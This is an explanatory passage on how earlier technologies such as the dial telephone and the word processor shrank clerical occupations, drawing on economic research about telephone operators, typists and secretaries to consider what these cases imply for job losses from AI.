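# Clerical and service jobs lost to earlier technologies, and what they imply for AI job loss

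## How a technology shrinks an occupation

Technological displacement is the loss of work that follows when a machine or program takes over tasks people were paid to do. The best-known examples come from farms and factories, but technology has also displaced clerical and service workers many times. In the United States, automatic switches took over connecting calls from telephone operators. Word processors took over typing from typists, accounting software took over much of clerks' arithmetic, and cash machines and then phones took over routine business from bank tellers. Travel websites took over bookings from travel agents, and streaming closed the shops where video rental clerks worked. These occupations shrank at very different speeds, and their workers fared differently.

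Interest in jobs lost to earlier technologies revived after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because generative AI, software that produces text and code on request, can do many of an office worker's daily tasks. How much we can learn from those losses about AI's effect on jobs depends on how a technology shrinks an occupation, a process that is less direct than it seems.

### Tasks, occupations and industries

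A task is a single activity within a job, such as adding up a column of figures. An occupation is a set of tasks. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation* defines occupation as the kind of work a person does and industry as the kind of business the employer is in. For example, teller is an occupation in the banking industry.

Tasks, occupations and industries can each decline without the others. *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, by the Boston University economist James Bessen, gives an extreme case of tasks disappearing while the occupation grew. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. An occupation can also shrink inside a healthy industry. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry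 grew (Fortune, 2026). And workers can lose their jobs when their industry shrinks, even if no machine has taken over their tasks. American steelmaking employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011. An electrician at a mill that closed lost a job even if electricians were in demand across town.

Automation, in which a machine does some or all of a task, is only one way a new technology can eliminate jobs. Bessen distinguishes it from obsolescence (cars removed the demand for carriages without automating carriage making), from offshoring, and from self-service, where customers do the work with a machine's help, as at an airline check-in kiosk. Online shopping also reduced employment in shops without automating what shop staff did, while warehouse and delivery work grew, according to the property news site GlobeSt in its summary of a column by John Burn-Murdoch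 of the *Financial Times*.

Complete automation of an occupation is rare. Of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he attributes mainly to automation. But an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its jobs without disappearing from the census.

Whether automation eliminates a job depends partly on how many tasks the job contains. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, compares a job of twenty tasks with a job of one. If a machine takes over one of the twenty tasks, the employer still needs someone for the other nineteen, and that person has more time for each, which may improve the work and make the worker more valuable. If the machine takes over the only task, the job is gone. Employers also have a stronger incentive to automate the last task in a job than the first.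 A $10 million system is a poor investment if it saves a twentieth of someone's day, but a much better one if it removes the last task keeping that person on the payroll. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that a job with many tasks could look safe for years, and even gain in value, then disappear very suddenly once machines elsewhere can do nearly all of it.

### Displacement and reinstatement

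The standard account of how automation affects the demand for labour comes from a 2019 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* contains a short summary. In their account, production consists of many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This displacement, on its own, lowers the demand for labour.

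Two forces work against displacement. The first is higher productivity. If a machine does a task more cheaply, output can expand, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people. Some of that demand arises in quite different businesses, because customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on others. The second is reinstatement, the growth of new tasks and jobs in which people have an advantage over machines. In theory, these forces need not outweigh displacement.

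Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but saves too little to create work elsewhere. Their example is the supermarket self-checkout. Shoppers do the cashier's work unpaid, but groceries get no cheaper, so nobody has extra money to spend on anything else. Bessen sees no particular reason to expect self-service to cause large job losses overall, since new jobs appear as old ones go. They disagree about the total number of jobs in the economy, but on either view there are fewer cashiers.

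Reinstatement has been large in the past. The share of American workers who farmed fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, while other kinds of work grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. More recently, David Autor and colleagues estimated that 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs that had come into existence since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*

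These figures measure how much new work appeared, not who got it. The move out of farming took a century, and many of the people who made it were farmers' children and grandchildren. Autor and colleagues find that new work pays more because it requires scarce new expertise, which a displaced clerk is unlikely to have. Expertise also matters within existing occupations. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use it to explain why the same software had opposite effects on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also suggest that displacement has sped up over the last three decades while reinstatement has weakened, so the farm example may make the present look better than it is.

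### When cheaper work means more jobs

Suppose 100 clerks process invoices for outside customers, and new software cuts the labour needed per invoice by a fifth. If customers want the same number of invoices processed as before, 80 clerks can do the work. But the service now costs less to provide, and if competition forces the price down, customers may buy more of it.

How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Call it e. Suppose first that labour is the whole cost, so that the price falls to 0.8 of its old level along with the labour. With a constant elasticity, the quantity sold changes by a factor of 0.8^(−e). Employment is labour per unit times the number of units, so it changes by

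0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1−e).

At e = 0.5 the factor is 0.89, so the firm needs 11 fewer clerks than its original 100. At e = 1.5 the factor is 1.12, so it needs 12 more. Employment falls when e is below 1 and rises when e is above 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) derives the same condition from a model in which price equals the wage divided by productivity.

But labour is seldom the whole cost. If it is half, the same software lowers the price only to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, and employment is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.9^(−e). Employment then grows only if e is greater than about 2.1.

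| Elasticity of demand (e) | Employment factor if labour is the whole cost | Employment factor if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 1.40 | 1.04 |

This is especially bad for clerical workers because their wages are often a small part of a product's cost. If clerks account for a tenth of the cost, a one-fifth saving on their labour lowers the price by 2%, and e would have to exceed 11 before the saving created any clerical jobs. The highest elasticity in Bessen's estimates is 6.77, for cars in 1910. Cheaper clerical work can still raise clerical employment if employers respond by opening more of the places that clerks staff, as American banks did with branches after the cash machine. If the employer instead keeps the saving as profit, the price does not change and employment falls to 80 clerks.

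Elasticities also change over time. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which by the same arithmetic implies roughly three times as much labour. Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of cloth far more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a set of clothes and go without curtains. As it gets cheaper, more uses become worth paying for, and sales rise faster than the price falls. Eventually most people have about as much cloth as they want, and further price cuts increase sales very little. Bessen puts the elasticity for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, and for steel at 3.49 in 1860 and 0.16 in 1982. Employment in both industries rose for decades and then fell, although technology kept raising output per worker.

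Bessen calls these estimates very rough, and they cover three manufacturing industries, so they are no evidence about the elasticity of demand for typing or travel bookings. But the pattern in those industries is a reason not to infer much from early job growth in other occupations, because a technology can add jobs for a generation and then start removing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the outcome of AI's productivity gains also depends on whether demand grows enough to absorb them.

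The formula leaves out competition between occupations. Typesetters lost their work to graphic designers with computers, not to a machine running by itself. Across American occupations, Bessen found that computer use was associated with employment growth of about 1.7% a year in the occupation using them, and with slower growth in other occupations in the same industry. The net association was growth of 0.45% a year, which Bessen cautions may not be causal. Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs and high-wage ones to gain them.

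### Who bears the loss

Employers can greatly shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone if they don't replace workers who retire, return to education or move into other work. In *Occupational separations*, Wolf and Lockard (2018) projected for the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics that 11.0% of all workers, and 11.2% of those in office and administrative support, would leave their occupation in an average year between 2016 and 2026.

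If 10% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers stop hiring, 90% of the workforce is left after one year, 81% after two, and about 35% (0.9^10) after ten. The occupation has then lost about 65% of its jobs without anyone being dismissed. Shrinking a workforce by not replacing the people who leave is called attrition.

In that example, the incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives, keep their jobs for as long as they want them. The loss falls on entrants, the people who would have joined later but now find no opening. Nobody counts them as displaced, and many of them never learn which job they would otherwise have had. When the decline is slower, employers still hire some entrants. If 10% of workers leave each year and employment falls by 3% a year, employers hire seven people a year for every hundred jobs, and the occupation is 26% smaller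 after a decade.

The real rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Wolf and Lockard count a change of occupation only when someone moves between broad groups. They do not count a typist who becomes a receptionist as leaving, so attrition from typing alone would be faster than their figure. However, their figure includes people who lost their jobs, and their method assumes that people leave shrinking occupations at the same rate as growing ones, which they concede may not be entirely valid. Rates also vary widely between kinds of work. In legal occupations the rate is 6.0% a year, so a ten-year hiring freeze would remove 46% of the jobs.

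Attrition protects current workers only while jobs disappear more slowly than workers leave. If an employer needs 30% fewer clerks within a year and 10% leave, it will lay off another 20%. Even if attrition keeps pace with job losses nationally, workers whose office closes still lose their jobs.

### Four questions for each case

The fall in an occupation's employment therefore says little until four other things are known.

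- What did the machine take over? It may have been a few tasks, nearly all of them, or the customer's whole reason for coming in.
- How fast did the jobs go, compared with the tenth or so of workers who leave in an ordinary year?
- Who lost: incumbents through dismissal, or entrants who never got in?
- Where did the work go, and where did the workers go? These can have quite different answers. The work may pass to a machine, to another occupation or to the customer, while the workers retire, retrain or take something worse.

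Employment statistics partly answer the second question, but the government revises its list of occupations every decade or so, and a job can disappear from one category and reappear in another. The statistics are much less useful for learning what happened to workers. The employment totals in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Definitions* count jobs, not individual people, and finding out what happened to a displaced worker requires records that follow the same person from one job to the next.

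## Telephone operators and the dial telephone

In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that operators were about 2% of the country's female workforce and 4% of its young, white, American-born working women. Operators were also about half the staff of AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States. AT&T later replaced most of their work with a machine that did one task. It did so in different cities in different years, so economists can compare cities that had the machine with cities that did not. Feigenbaum and Gross also matched census returns to family trees to follow operators from one job to the next.

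### Why switchboards became expensive

Every subscriber's line ran to a local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. When someone wanted to make a call, a light came on at the switchboard and an operator asked for the number. If she could reach the other line from her own board, she connected the two with a cord. In a city she usually had to pass the call to a second operator, who rang the number and completed the connection. Some calls needed a third operator to link two exchanges. The operator who took the request also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times, an operator who took requests handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, and one who completed connections handled 800 to 1,000, according to a companion paper on AT&T by Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

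This system became harder to run as it grew. N subscribers have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections between them, so 100 subscribers have 4,950 and 200 have 19,900. At 45,000 subscribers, the size of a modest city network, there are more than one billion. Most of those pairs never spoke, but operators had to be able to connect any of them. With more subscribers, operators had to reach more positions on the board and learn more exchange names, and more calls needed two or three operators to connect.

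Feigenbaum and Gross therefore model the cost of manual switching as roughly c × Q²/2, where Q is the number of subscribers in a city and c is the cost of serving each possible connection. If Q doubles, the total cost quadruples and the cost per subscriber doubles. The formula probably overstates how fast costs rose, since the number of American telephones grew about tenfold between 1902 and 1937 while calls grew only about sixfold. But AT&T's managers saw the same trend. A 1930 company document warned that at the current rate of growth AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

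### From switchboard to dial

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switch in 1889. A later version used a telephone with a rotary dial. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. Small independent companies bought the equipment, often for rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

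AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902 but found it neither cheaper nor better than operators. According to an article from the Richmond Fed, managers in the Bell System, AT&T's network of regional companies, also objected that automatic switching shifted more of the work to customers. Callers now had to enter the number themselves, so dialling was partly automation and partly self-service. In 1917, AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80%. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, although the Richmond Fed dates the system's first fully automated office to December 1921.

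Preparing an exchange took two to three years. The company had to get approval from regulators, install the switches, give every customer a new telephone, print new directories and teach people to dial. In cities with several exchanges it also had to change the numbers. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name followed by four digits, and they could not enter a name on a dial with only ten digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. The changeover itself, known as a cutover, took a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the lines to the new switches.

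The delay was long partly because so much had to change at once. Billing, telephone design, directories and emergency calls all relied on an operator answering. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model of AT&T, automating such a central task on its own loses money if the direct saving is smaller than the cost of the mismatch with the rest of the system. City size explains much of the remaining delay. Of the 50 largest cities in their data, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones.

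Dial telephones were 32% of all Bell telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The Depression slowed new installations, and wartime limits on copper then stopped them. Bell's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California (population about 2,000), closed in June 1978. State-run telephone services were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Dial service took about six decades to spread through the Bell System, but when a particular city switched over, most of its local switchboard jobs could disappear in one day.

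### What happened to the next generation

AT&T kept no complete list of cutovers, so Feigenbaum and Gross compiled one from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrate on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched to dial all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. They use the full census returns from 1910 to 1940 to compare how young women's work changed in cities with and without a cutover, allowing for differences in population.

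This comparison is only fair if the two groups of cities would otherwise have developed alike, and there is some reason to think they would have. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Young women's employment rates had also followed similar trends in both groups before the cutovers. If AT&T had automated mainly where employers were about to hire more women, automation would look less harmful than it was, but the results did not change when the economists controlled for each city's expected job growth.

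After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. These jobs had been about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. But many more than 2% had counted on such jobs at some point. Turnover was up to 40% a year, so an exchange with 100 operators had to hire as many as 40 women annually. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time between 1910 and 1940.

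Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. After a cutover, the share of all young, white, American-born women who worked as operators dropped by 0.66 percentage points, while the share in any kind of work rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43. Employment is unlikely to have fallen by as much as operator jobs did, but the data do not quite rule this out at the usual levels of statistical confidence. The economists also found no increase in the share who were married or still at school.

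The next table gives the percentage-point change in the share of working women in each occupation after a cutover. The women are again young, white and American-born.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
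| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Several of the smaller figures could be noise. The clearest gains are in restaurant work for both age groups and in typing and secretarial work for the older group. Typing paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but waiting tables, which absorbed most of the teenagers, paid less. The next generation still found work, but judged by the typical pay of the occupations they entered, working women aged 16 to 20 ended up about 2% worse off after a cutover, while those aged 21 to 25 lost almost nothing.

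### Why employment held up

Feigenbaum and Gross test six possible reasons why employment held up, and reject five of them.

Young women may have kept working only because they accepted lower wages. The 1940 census was the first to record wages, and the economists find no sign that wages fell in cities that had recently switched to dial. This is their weakest test, because it rests on 72 cities with cutovers and could have missed a change of up to 10% in either direction.

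They also checked whether would-be operators had pushed other people out of jobs. If so, young white women's share of employment in typing, restaurant work and similar occupations should have risen after a cutover. It did not, so other groups' employment in those occupations must have grown too.

The dial does not seem to have created similar new jobs for young women. The machines needed technicians, but nearly all of them were men. Young women's employment did not grow in other telephone company jobs or at the private switchboards of offices and hotels.

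The fourth explanation is the productivity effect described earlier, but telephone service did not get cheaper. AT&T often used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher rates, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. At least for customers, the dial telephone looks much like so-so automation by Acemoglu and Johnson's definition, although it let AT&T expand networks that would have been very costly with manual switching.

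The fifth possibility is that another technology, such as electricity or the car, arrived in the same cities at the same time as dial service and created jobs. This is unlikely, because the numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not change around the switch to dial.

The remaining explanation is new demand for the workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. The best evidence is that most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed a secretary or typist before. For example, a doctor who previously could not find a stenographer might now hire one to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross regard this as reinstatement, since the workers were doing familiar tasks in new settings. They did not find the same pattern in restaurants, where the gain was larger, so restaurants may have hired more people for the usual work. Since they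 reached this explanation partly by ruling out others, it is less certain than the finding that employment held up.

### The operators who lost their jobs

To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. About 35% of the operators in the 1920 census had a page there, and about half of those pages also linked to the 1930 census. Adding a second group traced from 1930 to 1940 brought the sample to about 27,000 operators.

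Women whose descendants research family history are not a random sample, so the economists gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace. They also found that a city's switch to dial did not affect the chance of tracing someone. They compared operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

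Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not. Dial replaced most local operators, but most would have left the job within ten years anyway. Judging by the comparison group, the 8 points represent about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. The effect was 12 to 14 points for women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job.

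Many of these older women did not find other work. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job a decade later, which accounts for more than half of the fall in their employment as operators. For younger women, the effect on employment was smaller, around 3 or 4 points, and less certain.

Operators who stayed in work often did worse than they otherwise would have. Compared with similar operators in cities without a cutover, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower. These figures use each occupation's median pay in 1940, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages. They therefore don't capture pay cuts among women who kept the same kind of job. Some of the older operators also moved away.

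Few former telephone company operators went to work on the switchboards of office buildings, although ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history site, gives the common account that many did. The number of operators working outside the telephone industry grew from about 6,000 in 1920 to about 41,000 in 1940, but cutovers raised the share of former telephone company operators in these jobs by at most one percentage point. Only about one in a hundred moved to other jobs within the telephone industry.

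In 1933, Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the U.S. Department of Labor, reported on a survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to the dial. As Feigenbaum and Gross summarise her findings, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work in other industries: ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards, four in factories, and the rest in jobs such as waitressing, nursing and hairdressing. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less in their new jobs. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find places for them, so employers also knew of the problem. Two cities cannot represent the whole country, and the Depression may have made it harder to find work, but the survey covers the months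 after a job loss, which a census taken every ten years does not.

### National numbers, the Depression and turnover

The national totals show little of this. The figures below, in thousands, come from Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts of operators in the telephone industry. "Young women" are white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, and their numbers are calculated from the economists' percentages.

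| Year | All operators | Young women | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73 | 52 | 21 |
| 1920 | 135 | 92 | 42 |
| 1930 | 182 | 108 | 74 |
| 1940 | 153 | 42 | 110 |

During the 1920s, AT&T converted almost a third of its telephones to dial, but the number of operators still rose by 35% because the network was growing so fast. In the 1930s, the number of operators fell by only 16%. But the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60%, while the number of other operators, mostly older women, rose by almost half. Dial equipment had taken over simple local calls. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed operators and were harder to handle, so companies preferred experienced staff.

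People blamed the dial for unemployment even though the number of operators rose in the 1920s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that dial service reduced job openings for operators by about two-thirds. A magazine article that year was headlined *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless*. That figure probably reflects jobs that were never created more than dismissals. Historic New England's *Women in the Workplace* puts the number of women operators at 235,000 in 1930. If a third of telephones were on dial and each needed only a third as many operators as a manual telephone, an entirely manual network would have employed about 67,000 more.

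The dial made the fall in the 1930s much steeper where it arrived, but something else, possibly the Depression, was reducing the hiring of young operators everywhere. Small towns allow a rough comparison because few of them had dial service by 1940. In places with 2,000 to 5,000 people, the share of working women aged 16 to 20 who were operators still fell from 4.0% to 1.9% over the decade. In cities of more than 200,000, where dial was common, it fell from 4.8% to 1.0%.

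A simple calculation supports this. Suppose dial exchanges needed 50 to 80% fewer young operators than manual ones, and nothing else changed. Raising the dial share from 32% to 60% would then have reduced the number of young operators by 17 to 30%, well short of the actual fall of 60%. The Depression probably caused much of the remaining fall, because telephone companies had less reason to hire and operators had less reason to leave. The Depression doesn't undermine the estimate of a 50 to 80% fall after a cutover, because that estimate compares cities with and without dial in the same years, and the slump affected both.

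High turnover should have let AT&T shrink its operator workforce with few dismissals. Turnover was up to 40% a year, according to internal AT&T memos. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would have 60% of its operators left after one year, 36% after two and 22% after three. Since AT&T spent two to three years preparing each cutover, it could in principle have reached its target staffing level through attrition alone. With turnover of 10%, three years of attrition would have reduced the workforce by only 27%.

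This was harder in practice because the switchboards needed a full staff until the changeover to dial, so companies had to bring in temporary operators for the final months. The 40% figure is also an upper estimate, and it combines teenagers who planned to stay for a year or two with women of 35 who planned to stay until they retired. Attrition worked well for the teenagers but did little for the older women, who bore the largest losses in the census data.

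### Operators after 1940

The occupation began its long decline only well after the dial had become common. According to ETHW, AT&T had more than 350,000 operators at a peak in the late 1940s, 98% of them women. That is more than twice the 1940 census figure for the whole telephone industry, so the two counts may not cover the same workers. Historic New England also describes operating as a popular job for women well into the 1950s and 1960s.

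The early dial systems left long-distance and collect calls to operators, and growth in the network kept them busy. More sophisticated switches later took over more of that work. Anyone judging automation's effect by the number of operators in 1930, or perhaps even in the late 1940s, would have concluded that it was harmless to the occupation. The delay resembles the one Bessen found in cotton and steel, but it had a different cause, because cutovers did not make telephone service cheaper for customers.

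### How far the result reaches

Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024), a blog post about this research, concludes that the ultimate answer to such disruption is growth in other kinds of employment. That was largely true for women who entered the labour market after their city switched to dial, but much less true for operators over 25, who lost work even though local offices and restaurants were hiring.

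Even for new entrants, the recovery depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The dial removed about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, so other employers had to hire only a small number of people. The dial also automated only one task. A young woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist, because no machine had yet taken over typing.

Demand for office workers was also rising quickly. About 20% of American women who worked outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates remove this national trend by comparing cities in the same year. But the jobs that young women found in cities with a cutover existed partly because of that trend, and the outcome could have been different if office employment had been shrinking.

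The loss of operator jobs was more likely to reduce young women's employment in cities where manufacturing dominated, probably because factories mostly hired men and created little office work for women. Employment also fell after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. Employers who are cutting staff have little reason to find new work for typists.

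AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and the young white women it hired could enter occupations that were closed to many others. The evidence on recovery therefore comes from a group with unusually good alternatives for women of the time.

Feigenbaum and Gross are still fairly confident that the result applies more widely. They point out that the dial displaced operators more abruptly than most automation is likely to displace workers today, which should have made adjustment harder. They acknowledge, however, that software, robots and AI could affect a much larger share of all jobs. AI poses a further difficulty because one system can answer calls, type letters and keep accounts. It could therefore reduce hiring in an occupation and, at the same time, in the jobs its workers would usually take instead.

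## Typists and secretaries after the word processor

Many young women who could no longer become telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s became typists and secretaries instead. Office work kept growing for decades, but machines eventually took over much of the typing too. The United States had about a million typists in 1970 and about 35,000 in 2025. Secretaries also typed a lot, yet there were more of them in 2025 than in 1970.

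### From the typing pool to the manager's keyboard

The typewriter originally created office jobs. It made accurate written records cheap but needed an operator, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, a post on the blog forklightning. By the 1950s and 1960s, many large organisations kept their typists in typing pools. In Chicago Booth's *History Offers a Reassuring Message on Automation*, the economist John Cochrane describes rooms the size of a basketball court, staffed almost entirely by women. A manager dictated a letter or wrote it by hand, and a typist turned it into a clean page.

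Much of a typist's work was retyping. Before the photocopier, a typist had to retype a document if the office needed more copies than carbon paper could produce at once. If the author changed a paragraph, the typist often had to retype the whole page or the whole report. The word processor stored the text, so she could change the paragraph and print a new copy.

Neither machine eliminated the typist's job. Many organisations responded to early word processing by setting up new central pools, where specialists typed long documents for a whole department. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, describes these pools as part of the first phase of office computing. The second phase began around 1978 to 1980, when small word processors and personal computers reached people who were not computer specialists.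 By 1985, many executives who would never have used a typewriter were drafting their own letters and reports.

Before the word processor, managers had little direct contact with office machinery. In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, Manthorpe describes secretaries and clerks as the unavoidable link between a manager and the ability to get things done. Even NASA's engineers relied on technical typists to type their equations. A slow and inaccurate typist wasted a lot of paper on a typewriter, but could correct mistakes on a computer screen and print a clean page. Once a manager had drafted a letter on a computer, giving it to a typist would only have meant typing it again.

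With personal computers, managers, engineers and lawyers did their own typing. People probably typed more than before, but as part of other jobs. Employment statistics record the loss of typists' jobs but not the extra time that other workers spend typing.

### What happened to the jobs

Comparing employment over this period is difficult because the Census Bureau reorganised its list of occupations in 1980. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) converts the 1980 figures to the 1970 categories, using Census Bureau estimates of how many people in each old category belonged in each new one. The 2025 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that leaves out the self-employed. It counts typists under "word processors and typists" and groups secretaries with administrative assistants.

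| Occupation (thousands) | 1970 | 1980 | May 2025 | Change, 1980–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists | 1,042 | 800 | 35 | −96% |
| Secretaries | 2,876 | 4,058 | 3,285 | −19% |
| File clerks | 383 | 316 | 73 | −77% |

Some typing jobs counted as lost may still exist under another title. For example, the 2025 survey lists almost 2.5 million general office clerks, whose duties include typing and filing. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the difference between typists and secretaries is too large for job classification alone to explain.

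The number of typists fell by 23% in the 1970s, before most offices had personal computers, while the number of secretaries rose by almost 1.2 million. The number of stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand, had been falling for longer, from about 283,000 in 1960 to 92,000 in 1980. But the number of keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards for computers, rose from 290,000 to 382,000 in the 1970s. That kind of work later declined too, and the 2025 survey counts only 127,000 data entry keyers.

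The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, which draws on a survey of households, has annual figures for typists from 2000. The number of full-time typists fell from 282,000 in 2000 to 114,000 in 2010 and 36,000 in 2019. The average decline was about 10% a year, close to the rate at which office workers normally leave their occupation. Employers could have achieved most of this decline by attrition, but only if they hired almost no new typists. In some years attrition would not have been enough. For example, the estimate fell by 38% between 2007 and 2008, although part of that drop may be sampling error.

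In the household survey, the number of full-time typists recovered from 23,000 in 2021 to 48,000 in 2025. This is probably noise too, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' much larger employer survey shows a fall from 41,930 to 35,010 over the same period. In *Fastest declining occupations*, the Bureau projects that the number of typists will fall by 34% between 2025 and 2035, the fastest decline of any occupation. It projects a 16% fall for file clerks.

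### Why secretaries lasted longer

A typist in a pool essentially only typed, while a secretary also answered the phone, arranged meetings, kept files and dealt with visitors. In an office with one secretary, a word processor gave her more time for this other work, and Hunt and Hunt point out that the employer did not intend to eliminate her job. This fits Imas's comparison of jobs with one task and jobs with twenty.

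Even so, secretaries' share of American jobs halved, from 4.2% in 1980 to 2.1% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* gives several reasons: staff prepare their own documents, managers do tasks that secretaries once did, and many executive secretaries now support more than one manager.

Demand for medical secretaries, by contrast, has grown with healthcare. They take simple medical histories, arrange hospital admissions and process insurance payments. In May 2025 there were about 962,000 of them, 29% of all secretaries. Firsthand's careers page *Secretaries* gives an earlier count of 623,400, compared with the Bureau's 850,000 for 2024. Over the same period, the number of executive secretaries fell from 593,400 to 502,800 and the number of legal secretaries from 171,800 to 156,300. The earlier figures are undated, so they show the direction of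 change but not its speed.

The largest group, general secretaries, is shrinking slowly. Their number fell by 1.8% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. In *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the Bureau projects a further 6% fall by 2035. A year earlier, it projected a 2% fall between 2024 and 2034. At either rate, employers would still need to hire many secretaries to replace those who leave. The earlier projection included about 358,000 openings a year for all types of secretary, roughly a tenth of the jobs in the occupation.

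### What forecasters expected

Around 1980, the US Department of Labor expected 4.8 million new clerical jobs by 1990, according to Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*. The department had good reason for optimism. Riche (1982), one of its economists, recalled that early office computers had also prompted predictions of large clerical job losses, but the number of clerical workers almost tripled between 1950 and 1980. Riche concluded that employment could rise alongside new technology as long as the economy kept growing.

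The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought this history was no longer a reliable guide. In a 1982 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over functions of the nervous system. He and the economist Faye Duchin then tried to calculate the effect and published their projections in a 1984 report and a 1986 book.

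Leontief and Duchin used an input-output model, which represents the economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. For each industry, the model specifies how much of each kind of labour goes into a unit of output. Leontief and Duchin reduced those amounts according to how quickly they expected computers to spread and how much time they expected computers to save.

Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70% of typists would have word processors by 1990 and that a word processor would save 80% of typing time. A given amount of typing would then need 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44 times as much labour as before. They also assumed that about a quarter of secretaries typed full time and that the rest typed for a fifth of their time. On these assumptions, typing was about 39% of secretarial work, and word processors alone would save about 22% of secretaries' time. They expected further savings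 from linked office systems.

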